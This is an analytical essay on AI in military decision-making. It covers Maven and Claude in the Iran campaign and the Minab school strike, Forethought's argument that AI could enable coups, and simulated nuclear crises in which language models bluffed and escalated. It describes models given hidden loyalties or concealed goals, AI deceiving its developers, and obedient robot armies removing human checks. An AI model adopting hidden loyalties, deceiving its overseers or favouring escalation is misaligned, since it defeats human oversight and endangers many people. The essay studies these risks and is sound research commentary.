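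Diplomacy has concentrated on the final decision to launch. The November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi would let both countries use AI to interpret sensor data, estimate the enemy's intentions and write the list of options, as long as humans made that decision. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such commitments, call China's agreement a valuable first step but say that much work remains. In September 2026 Kimball wrote that the nuclear-armed states had still not held sustained talks on how each would put human control into practice or enforce it. That July, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts appealed from Rome for governments to act, with help from AI developers.

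### AI in the Iran campaign

The US-Israeli war against Iran is the largest public case of commanders relying on AI under pressure. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Maven suggested targets, gave precise coordinates, ranked the targets by importance and evaluated strikes afterwards. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that Maven identified which friendly unit was best placed to attack and generated courses of action, including the munitions to use. These tasks cover the stages from assessment to generating options, which a nuclear warning would also pass through.

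Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic model inside the system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets and instead helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. The Pentagon was already replacing Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on how the model could be used.

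Humans kept the formal decision to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, said that people would always decide what to shoot and when, while AI cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Pentagon demonstrations in which a user picks a target the software has detected, compares the available weapons and orders the strike.

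O'Connor reports that more than 1,000 targets, including Iran's supreme leader, were struck in the first 24 hours, or roughly one every minute and a half. The United States and Israel had spent thousands of hours building target lists before the war, so people did not necessarily have only a minute and a half to check each target. It matters more how well they checked those lists, and whether they checked them again before firing.

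Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. Better accuracy would not fix this kind of overreliance, because a campaign can fail even if every target is correctly identified. Likewise, in a nuclear crisis, a president with a perfectly accurate list of enemy launch sites would still have to judge whether attacking them was wise.

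### What part AI played at Minab

People cite the 28 February strike on the school in Minab more often than any other case. First-hand reporting supports a narrower claim than the usual description of the strike as an AI error.

The Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting from March, gives the military's early findings. Officers at US Central Command set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still labelled the school building a military target because it had once been part of the naval base next door. Investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing tools were to blame. Officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they thought was a familiar kind of human error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not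 AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, heard the same from former military officials and people who knew about the campaign.

The Washington Post was more cautious. Its reporters established that the school was on an American target list, but not how it got there or whether AI had a role. A former senior defence official warned against concluding too quickly that Maven or generative AI was involved, and expected that the site had been on a list for years. Other people familiar with the process said that, because the campaign moved so fast, older targets may not have been vetted again.

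According to The Decoder's summary of a later Los Angeles Times investigation, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the old entry.

People had another chance to catch the mistake. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's own target-development platform had built-in alerts about outdated intelligence, and that people, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to verify it again.

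This last detail is hard to explain by automation bias alone, because people who trusted the software too much would presumably have heeded its warning to check. They seem instead to have been in a hurry, and to have trusted an old record more than a warning about it. But AI may have contributed to the hurry by producing and ranking targets faster than staff could verify them. Bloomberg later reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among several causes. This is compatible with AI having added to the hurry, but the public does not know what form the overreliance took.

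The official record is still incomplete. The Associated Press (2026) reported in early July that there was no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike. Later that month, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows such a strike, and that Central Command had restricted the findings of a separate inquiry to a handful of officers. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace the usual review and that the failures behind the strike went back years.

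On this evidence, AI did not create the false label. None of these reports shows that AI chose the school, though Maven could have ranked it or passed it on among thousands of other targets. Agahi uses Minab to warn about unverified AI assessments, which goes somewhat beyond the first-hand reporting. Minab is better evidence that a military in a hurry will skip checks, even when its own software prompts it to make them.

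It is uncertain how far this applies to nuclear decisions. A president would face one warning instead of thousands of targets, and many senior people would be looking at it. But they would have only minutes to catch an error, whereas repeated reviews missed the Minab error for years.

### Whether AI could make false alarms rarer

The obvious reply is that people and older machines make mistakes too, and AI might make fewer. The false alarms of 1980 and 1983 happened without modern AI. Software trained on thousands of cloud reflections might have recognised the one that triggered the Soviet satellites' false alarm, and software that monitored equipment for faults might have caught the bad chip. More automation could also have helped at Minab. The Decoder mentions a proposal for software to compare military targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a human. Even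 a crude version might have flagged the school.

Geist and Lohn suggest that an AI adviser to leaders, if proven effective, could reduce human error and make each side's behaviour more transparent to the other, so that fewer wars would start from miscalculation.

This reply seems right about the sensors, but the disagreement is about how people would respond to the improvement. The danger from false alarms depends on how often they occur and how likely a leader is to act on one. If AI cut false alarms by 90% but made leaders twenty times more likely to act on the rest, the danger would double. Fewer false alarms might instead lead to calmer and better decisions, since operators who see them constantly may stop taking any alarm seriously.

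Designers also have to set the threshold for an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. A state that already feared for its second-strike force would be tempted to set it low, so political fear could offset some of the benefit of better technology.

One could reasonably want AI that checks sensors for faults and looks for innocent explanations, and be much more wary of AI that merges the evidence into one score or drafts the response. An error by the first kind can still do harm, for example by leading people to dismiss a real attack, but it doesn't push anyone towards launching.

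### What would settle the matter

A government could test some of this in the exercises that military crews already run. It could give some crews an AI assistant and others their usual tools, insert the same false alarm, and count how often each group passed it on. It could also replay the recorded data from past alarms through the new software. Neither test would reproduce the fear of a real crisis, but they would measure the rate of automation bias, which people now argue about publicly using only analogies.

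The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out a new generation of fail-safe reviews that takes account of AI. It describes these reviews as comprehensive, independent and regular examinations of how well nuclear systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but these assumptions may no longer hold. The new reviewers would also need an unusual mix of skills, because the people who build frontier models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

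A review would be most useful to this argument if it established whether the sources of warning are still independent of one another. Reviewers would have to trace each source back to its sensors and check whether any of them share a model, training data or a supplier. They could also check whether officers can still see the raw data when the software gives them a summary, and how many minutes a leader actually has to decide.

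Most of the results would have to stay secret, since a list of weaknesses in a warning system would help an attacker. Governments could still disclose which tasks they allow AI to do, which they forbid, and whether independent reviewers have checked. That would also help ease fears about second-strike forces, if rivals believed the disclosures. Publishing the Minab investigation would be easier, because the strike is over and the main facts are already known.

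Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation, and that they move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Moving away from prompt retaliation would help whichever view of AI turns out to be right, because leaders could wait to see whether a reported attack was real before deciding how to respond.

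## The case that advanced AI could give a small group an army

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues most fully that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy. It concerns AI that does exactly what its owner wants, when the owner wants to seize a country. RAND, by contrast, asked what an AI hostile to humanity could do, and Kimball worries about AI misleading leaders.

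### Why coups need other people

Even a dictator depends on people to carry weapons, run ministries and keep the economy going, and those people can refuse. Davidson and colleagues regard human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power. In 1973, for example, the US Justice Department's two most senior officials resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Soldiers have often refused to help with coups.

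Some of the report's figures appear to contradict this. It cites coups that succeeded with 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and only 10 in Ghana. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh to argue that soldiers dread fighting one another and mostly side with whoever they expect to win. A handful of plotters can therefore succeed if everyone else believes that the army already supports them. In a mature democracy, soldiers expect their comrades to defend the constitution, so that belief rarely takes hold.

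Plotters also need people after they seize power. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread and it could not run the country well without the rest of society.

AI could weaken both constraints. Robots that obeyed one leader would replace soldiers who might refuse orders, and AI that did the work of officials and employees would make strikes much less effective. The new rulers could eventually replace even their own supporters. Automation would not have to be complete. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of the military's AI systems were loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing, so a rule that military AI should stay inactive in a constitutional crisis might not prevent a coup.

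### Loyalty and access

The simplest danger is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A head of state would not need to hide that loyalty, because in many countries the head of state already commands the armed forces. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. If robots replaced the operators and still simply followed instructions, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. Davidson told AXRP that such an army would clearly go against the intention of the US constitution, but was not confident that the text forbids it.

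Better instructions are hard to write. An army could train its robots to obey both the law and the president, but it would also have to specify what they should do when the two conflict, or when the president and the courts disagree about what the law is. Many people would also be uneasy about a weapon that decided for itself which orders were lawful. A government that feared war might deploy the robots before anyone had settled the question. Progress in alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, would not remove this danger, because a robot army that obeys its commander perfectly is already aligned with the commander.

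An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI companies the most likely culprits because they control how the systems are built. Concerns about AI deception usually involve a model that acquires its own aims by accident, whereas here a person would put the aim there on purpose. Researchers have already trained models to conceal goals in experiments. But in 2025 the report described such deception as basic and easy to discover, and Davidson thought it would be very hard for a company to get away with it.

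The authors are concerned about a later period, when AI does most of the work of developing AI. Few employees would then see the process, and outside auditors might have much weaker AI than the company they were checking. The report accepts that detection might keep up, but this is uncertain.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control AI much stronger than anyone else's. Rising costs could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, or a government could merge them into one national project. Access could also narrow inside a company. Hundreds of researchers now need the strongest models to do their work, but if AI replaced those researchers, only a few executives might still have access.

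A rough calculation in the report shows how large a workforce those executives could have. The research group Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the largest AI company would have enough hardware for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI got as much out of each operation as a brain does, the company could run between

10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion

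copies working at human speed. The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom, and everything depends on the "if". The calculation suggests that a shortage of computers would not stop a company from running a very large AI workforce, but it says nothing about when AI will be good enough to make one useful.

A four-month lead would be fairly ordinary at the recent pace of progress, but it could matter a great deal if AI sped up its own development. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that the first four months after full automation of AI research would bring as much progress as three years at the recent pace. A rival four months behind would then trail by about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

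Exclusive access also seems to be the weakest risk factor on its own. Davidson told AXRP that it was "a lot less clear" that a president could use it to stage a coup unless loyal AI systems were also in place throughout the state. Open loyalty, by contrast, could be enough for a coup even without brilliant strategic advice.

### The AI that the argument assumes

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills most useful for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. It could also do physical work through robots able to replace human soldiers completely. The researchers worry most about a military that has deployed such robots widely. In April 2025 they described the necessary capabilities as "far beyond those we see today".

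The report is therefore a conditional forecast, not a description of 2026. It argues that if AI reaches this level and institutions adopt it without strong safeguards, coups will become much easier. It says that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly overtake human experts within five or ten years. It also cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone. It makes no claim about how many people would attempt a coup.

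AI may not gain all the required abilities at the same time. Davidson expected strategic planning to lag behind coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check an answer during training. Nobody can check a political strategy that way, because its results may take years to appear and depend on what many other people do. AI had become persuasive faster than Davidson expected. In one experiment, which Davidson cited from memory, AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum ranked among the most persuasive. But persuading officers to break their oath would be much harder than winning over strangers in an online debate.

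Physical robots are further behind, and no army is known to have machines that can do everything its soldiers do. One of the report's scenarios needs factories that can produce a force with almost no human workers, though it does not need robots already in military service. Such factories would face the barrier RAND identified, which is that AI depends on people to keep physical systems running. Of the developments in the forecast, cyber offence looks closest to coming true.

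### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, for defensive use under a programme called Project Glasswing. The next month a forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, argued that the release made some kinds of coup more plausible, because a smaller group could use such a model to cause serious disruption at a politically sensitive moment. The post also objected that a private company was deciding who could use the model and who could prepare against it, without agreed rules or democratic accountability.

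The claim about disruption is partly right. If a task that once took a team of experts now takes fewer people, fewer people can refuse to do it or report it. But Forethought's scenario of a coup by hacking also requires armed forces made up largely of autonomous machines. Mythos does not bring such forces closer, and without them a cyberattack gives the attacker no soldiers. The post also describes a less dramatic scenario, in which the group uses its existing political and security connections to claim authority. The plotters might need fewer allies, but those allies could still refuse or report the plot, so the check that Forethought fears losing would remain. One reader, who claimed some hacking experience, replied that a software exploit is rarely the pivotal action and that young people with ordinary tools can already break into important systems.

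Mythos also continued a trend. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, models already had sophisticated cyber abilities throughout 2025, and these abilities improved markedly in February 2026, two months before Mythos was announced. If a forecast of coup risk rose sharply after the April announcement, it was therefore probably too low in March.

The point about who decides is stronger. Just Security expects organisations to move to services protected by a few large companies with early access, which would improve security but concentrate responsibility for it. Yet Glasswing gave the model to several independent organisations, and Forethought recommends that kind of sharing. In June, Anthropic also put a model of this class on general release with safeguards. So access in the spring of 2026 was restricted, but this was far from one person having sole use of AI that nobody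 else could match.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether restricting access helps. One argued that a unique asset becomes more tempting to steal or seize the longer it stays unique, and that wide release would quickly make its discoveries worthless. Wide release would work only if defenders could fix flaws as fast as attackers found them. Another reader expected the first AI-enabled takeovers in "rogue countries", and the post's author agreed that states with weak institutions might be most exposed. Davidson worries more about countries such as China and Russia, whose leaders have already removed many of the checks on their power.

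### Forethought's safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to write rules against helping with coups, audit their models for hidden loyalties, maintain security that even senior executives cannot get around, and give several independent groups access to their strongest systems. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one provider and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. They also want governments to avoid putting all frontier development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

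Unclear orders are a problem for any such rules. If an AI followed the private intentions of whoever wrote its rules, that person would have too much power. If it deferred to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If it interpreted the text for itself, someone might find a loophole. The paper recommends a huge effort to test models on difficult cases in advance, which would reduce surprises but wouldn't settle who should decide how the rules apply.

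They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but they expect some to survive, including technically enforced terms of service. Later events in the United States cast doubt on that example. In its dispute with the Pentagon over Claude, Anthropic ruled out autonomous weapons without human oversight, among other uses, according to the American Action Forum. The government declared the company a supply chain risk. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 then ordered the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that restrict how it uses their technology. A president who can replace any supplier that sets limits has largely escaped this safeguard, though one can reasonably object to a private company setting limits on an elected government.

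### Suppliers, rivals and legitimacy

Militaries already buy from several suppliers and test what they buy. Davidson told AXRP that this helps to explain why arms manufacturers do not stage coups, because several would have to collude and they would still need soldiers to use the weapons. But autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, Davidson argued, and one company's AI might end up designing most of those weapons. Davidson also conceded, however, that "the military isn't stupid". It already looks for foreign sabotage, and an automated force would consist of hundreds of different systems that one company might never manage to control. Davidson therefore thinks a coup would be technically harder for a company than for a head of state, who could act in the open.

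The Pentagon's recent record gives this objection mixed support. On 1 May 2026 it increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier AI on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. But Kane and Chaudhry found that it has far too little capacity to evaluate the models independently and relies on the suppliers' own tests. Its policy is to adopt new models within 30 days of release. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office by about half. The Brennan Center questions whether the Pentagon can get the data it needs to check proprietary systems. Other armed forces may face similar problems, since SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes many militaries as under pressure to buy AI faster than their usual procurement allows.

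Even excellent testing would do little to prevent open loyalty. Testers normally check whether a system works and follows orders, and a robot that obeyed the president in every situation would pass. Having eight suppliers would not help either if all eight had to build in that obedience. Competition and testing protect much better against a hidden loyalty, because a company would have to deceive the military and its rivals would have a strong incentive to expose the deception.

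Another objection is that opponents would have powerful AI too. Developers' costs at the frontier were growing about 2.5-fold a year when the report appeared, but the computing power needed to reach any given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. A rival could therefore match a leading model two years later with about a ninth of the computing power. Four groups trained models near the frontier in the two decades to 2020, and more than twenty had done so since. Davidson and colleagues mention these trends but think the pressures towards concentration are stronger. Their case relies heavily on AI research speeding itself up, because rivals who take two years to catch up could do little to stop a leader who needs only a few months.

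Having similar AI would also help opponents less if the government owned the robots. A legislature might have an equally good model to advise it but could not install that model in the army's machines. Rival AI would be a much stronger check if it ran part of the armed forces. Davidson accepts that it would be much less clear that a coup could succeed if another company's systems controlled half the military.

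Legitimacy may be the hardest thing to automate, because judges, foreign governments and ordinary citizens decide for themselves whether to accept a new ruler. Davidson agrees that a leader with a robot army would still want people to see the government as legitimate, and so would use as little force as possible. The authors reply that such a leader could survive without public support once AI did the work that people might withhold. But while replacing a few battalions might be enough to take a capital, surviving a general strike would mean automating power stations, hospitals, ports and farms. For some years after the first capable military robots appear, a leader might be able to seize power with them but still be unable to govern.

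A company planning to give its AI a hidden loyalty would also have reason to hesitate because an AI that could deceive everyone else might be deceiving the company too. A coup would then hand power to the AI. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop an executive who was already willing to deploy the system widely, but agrees that serious concern about misalignment would help.

### Where the three views part

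The three views are compatible. AI might be unable to cause extinction, yet be dangerous as an adviser in a nuclear crisis and eventually very useful to someone planning a coup. The important disagreements are about what AI can do and who controls it, and evidence can at least narrow them.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| How do AI models treat escalation? | Leaders who rely on AI are in more danger if it favours force, and in less if it favours restraint |
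| Can AI get into leaders' communications? | Sceptics expect other people and channels to expose a false message, but leaders in a crisis may have no time to check |
| Can AI take control of infrastructure and keep it? | RAND treats access to physical systems as a barrier, while the Mythos argument requires only disruption at a bad moment |
| How far can AI replace weapons engineers? | Forethought assumes AI better than the best of them, and people who refuse to build a weapon are a check only while someone needs them |
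| Can anyone build and run an armed force without many people? | If it still takes thousands of workers and technicians, they can refuse or raise the alarm |
| Who has access to the strongest AI? | Narrow access could give a few people an overwhelming advantage, while wide access could arm criminals as well as defenders |

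## How models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Language models that play national leaders in simulated crises readily threaten to use nuclear weapons. How often they then use these weapons has ranged from almost never to every time, depending on the game's rules and the wording of the question. If leaders rely on AI to list their options, the list might lean towards force.

### Payne's tournament

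Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the best-known experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. Three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in total. One state had more nuclear weapons and more accurate ones, while the other had a far larger army, much like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

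Payne wrote seven crises. In one, allies were watching to see whether the leader would back down, and in two others a rising power challenged a declining one. These three could run for up to 40 turns. The other four, which had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, were a race for the last accessible deposits of strategic minerals, a standoff like the one over Berlin, a plot to overthrow the government, and intelligence that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack.

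On each turn a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its real one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models received only written descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each option a number, such as 125 for hinting at nuclear use, 450 for a tactical strike and 1,000 for full strategic war. After some nuclear-level choices, the program raised the action by one to three steps to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. Only the side that had the accident was told that it was one.

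The three models played very differently. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, which earned it trust. At middle levels of escalation, however, it went further than announced 70 percent of the time. It threatened the enemy's cities in most of its games but never attacked them. Gemini was erratic, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time. It was the only model to deliberately choose full strategic war, on the fourth turn of a game about an imminent attack.

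Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It was so cautious without a deadline that it lost all four games against the other models, but it won six out of eight with one. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 (moving tactical weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning) with one.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest choice, made 45 times, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The models could have told an opponent that an escalation was accidental, but none did, and their opponents read the accidents as aggression. This may be the result most relevant to real crises, since leaders have hotlines partly to explain accidents.

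### What the figures count

Payne's paper found that nuclear signalling and tactical nuclear use each occurred in 95 percent of the games, and press accounts reported the figure in different ways. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the figure to signalling in its headline and to tactical use in a quotation from Payne.

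| Figure | What it measures | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Games in which both sides at least hinted at nuclear use | 20 of 21 |
| 95% | Games in which at least one side reached the level of tactical use or higher | 20 of 21 |
| 76% | Games in which at least one side reached the level of strategic threats or higher | 16 of 21 |
| 25% | Nuclear-level actions, including hints and threats, after which the opponent de-escalated | About 67 of 268 |
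| 18% | The same, for actions at the level of tactical use or higher | An appendix gives 4 of 28, or 14% |
| 86% | Games with at least one accidental escalation | 18 of 21 |

Even the tactical figure may slightly overstate nuclear use. It covers every option at 450 or above, and two of those above 450 are threats, so a game in which a leader threatened to destroy cities would count even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats that did not bring the full consequences of nuclear war, so the number of games with an actual strike may be a little below 20.

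Twenty-one games is also a small sample. If the games were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 77 to 99 percent for tactical use and about 55 to 89 percent for strategic threats. The real uncertainty is larger because the games were not independent: the same three models kept meeting in the same seven crises. In the only game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played itself, and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use in 40 turns. A tournament with more games of that kind would probably have produced a rate of tactical use well below 95 percent.

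Payne's own essay about the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), says that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. In the paper, 25 percent is the rate after all nuclear-level actions, most of which were hints or threats, and the rate after tactical use is 18 percent. The appendix gives 14 percent, which may differ by only one response, since 4 of 28 is 14 percent and 5 of 28 is 18 percent. By any of these figures, escalation seldom made the other side back down, though 28 cases are too few to give a precise rate.

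The 86 percent figure for accidents is easy to misread because the paper gives the same number for the share of games that ended in a knockout and for the share of Claude's games that reached the tactical level. Accidents matter most in the three games that reached full strategic war. Gemini chose that level in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, and the program raised both to 1,000, the level of full strategic war.

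A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals for GPT-5.2 still include these accidents. Payne clearly states which escalations were accidental, but the objection is fair for readers who see only the charts. An accident could also turn a nuclear threat into a tactical strike, because the two are adjacent on the scale. Excluding accidents might therefore lower the 95 percent figure too. GPT-5.2 still deserves only limited credit for restraint, since 725 on the scale meant several tactical nuclear strikes.

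### Rules that reward escalation

The scoring gave the models a reason to escalate. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A model that answered an attack with restraint therefore lost territory. A threat against cities earned its full value only once either side had reached the level of tactical nuclear use. Payne meant this rule to preserve the distinction between threatening and using nuclear weapons, but it also gave a player who wanted to make strong threats a reason to use nuclear weapons.

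Nuclear war had much milder consequences in the game than it would in reality. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for civilian deaths. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose full strategic war on the same turn. In two of the games with deadlines, one side won with a nuclear strike on the last turn.

These rules make it less surprising that no model made a concession. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding was a losing move under the scoring rules. Real leaders sometimes concede because they care about things other than winning, such as their citizens' lives. The models could have considered such things too, and GPT-5.2 did to some extent when it tried to keep its strikes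 away from population centres.

Some of the briefings also encouraged nuclear use. In the crisis about an imminent attack, Payne told the models that the side which struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that launched early was close to following instructions. But the briefing did not compel an early launch. In its game against Gemini, Claude treated the intelligence as doubtful and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions.

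Payne anticipated the complaint that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave like Cold War strategists. Payne replies that a recognisable setting lets models draw on what they have learned, that each model played both states, and that the same briefings produced three very different styles of play. This is a good answer to the claim that the prompts dictated the results, but we cannot tell from it how much the scoring raised escalation overall, because every game used the same scoring.

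The effect of deadlines is hard to isolate for a similar reason. Each deadline belonged to a particular crisis, and Payne accepts that the two can't be fully separated. On the last turn of one minerals race, where nothing as serious as survival was at stake, GPT-5.2 was behind, used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. It reasoned that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". This counts against the possibility that GPT-5.2 escalated because some of the crises with deadlines threatened its state's survival. The deadline does seem to have mattered, though a proper test would run the same crisis with and without one.

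### The same model in other tests

Two studies from August 2026 tested GPT-5.2 alongside several newer models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single move in a game where only their own side had nuclear weapons, the enemy could not retaliate and a launch always won. The English prompt deliberately left out civilians and ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 runs of each situation, whether its side was losing, level with the enemy or going to win anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when it was losing and never in the other two situations.

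Some models behaved very differently depending on the language. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese, where its reasoning often included the moral consequences. One extra instruction about how to reason raised the English rate to 93 percent. A military that tested a model in only one language and with one wording could therefore badly misjudge it. Several models refuse to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so the launch rates in this game are also a poor guide to what they would tell an official seeking advice.

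Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave models a task closer to an adviser's job in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Their team, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend a course of action to a real state, with no opponent to beat and no score. For the escalation part of the study, experts wrote 76 crises, each with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

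GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results.

| Test | What the model had to do | What escalation earned | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Territory | Tactical level or higher in 1 of 6 games, counting the game against itself twice |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | Territory, with defeat final at the deadline | Tactical level or higher in 8 of 8 games |
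| Touchent, in English | Choose one move against an enemy that could not retaliate | Certain victory | Launched in all 90 runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one option to a nuclear-armed state | Nothing | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

Calling GPT-5.2 cautious or aggressive by nature therefore makes little sense. The lowest rate comes from the only study that did not reward escalation, which suggests that much of Payne's 95 percent came from the rules. But Jensen and colleagues also asked for one decision at a time, so their models never faced an opponent who had just broken a promise or a position that had been getting worse for ten turns. Such pressure might lead the same models to escalate further even when the rules do not reward it.

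In the same study, the models recommended nuclear threats much more often than nuclear use, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model. A threat can be dangerous in itself, and in Payne's games threats usually failed to make the other side back down. It is unclear whether the models recommend threats too often, because nobody has asked human experts the same questions. Some recommendations may reflect real doctrine. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States.

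The models also often changed their answers, which is a more practical problem for anyone who wants advice. The researchers asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could ask the same model the same question and get opposite impressions of how serious the crisis was. Consistency would not make a model safe, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight and also chose nuclear use most often.

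A fixed list of options may also distort the results. In a small sample of questions on escalation and other nuclear policy, the researchers let the models reject the whole list. The models proposed 40 alternatives, only one of which had a nuclear element. Most combined the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

### Comparisons with people

Two experiments from 2024 made this subject prominent, and both involved researchers from Stanford University and its Hoover Institution. In one, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the other, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that small changes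 to the scenario affected the models considerably. The models in both experiments are now several generations old, so their exact rates of escalation matter little today.

The comparison with experts is still valuable because none of the three 2026 studies included human players. But participants in that comparison had no nuclear options, so it does not show whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models did.

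The lack of a human comparison weakens Payne's argument about the nuclear taboo, the norm against nuclear use that has held since 1945. Payne found little horror at nuclear war in the models' reasoning and concluded that they treated tactical nuclear weapons as one more step in a conflict. An anonymous online critique, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, argues that such a claim requires human players in the same games. The critique hints at a political motive for the study without good evidence and miscounts some of the games, but it is right on this point, because people who know they are playing a game may also show little horror.

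Payne offers two explanations for the models' behaviour. They may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Or the nuclear taboo may be weaker than it looks, because we can only study crises that ended without nuclear use. If the second explanation is right, the models might be a fair guide to what people would do under enough pressure.

### What the games can show about real crises

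Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that a game between two models is not really a wargame. Ankit Panda studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie designs wargames at Berkeley. They argue that wargames exist to study how people make judgements under pressure, while games between models produce data about models. Much of a wargame's value comes from the discussion afterwards, in which players explain what they were thinking. Panda and Reddie also think Payne's paper is more careful than the headlines about it.

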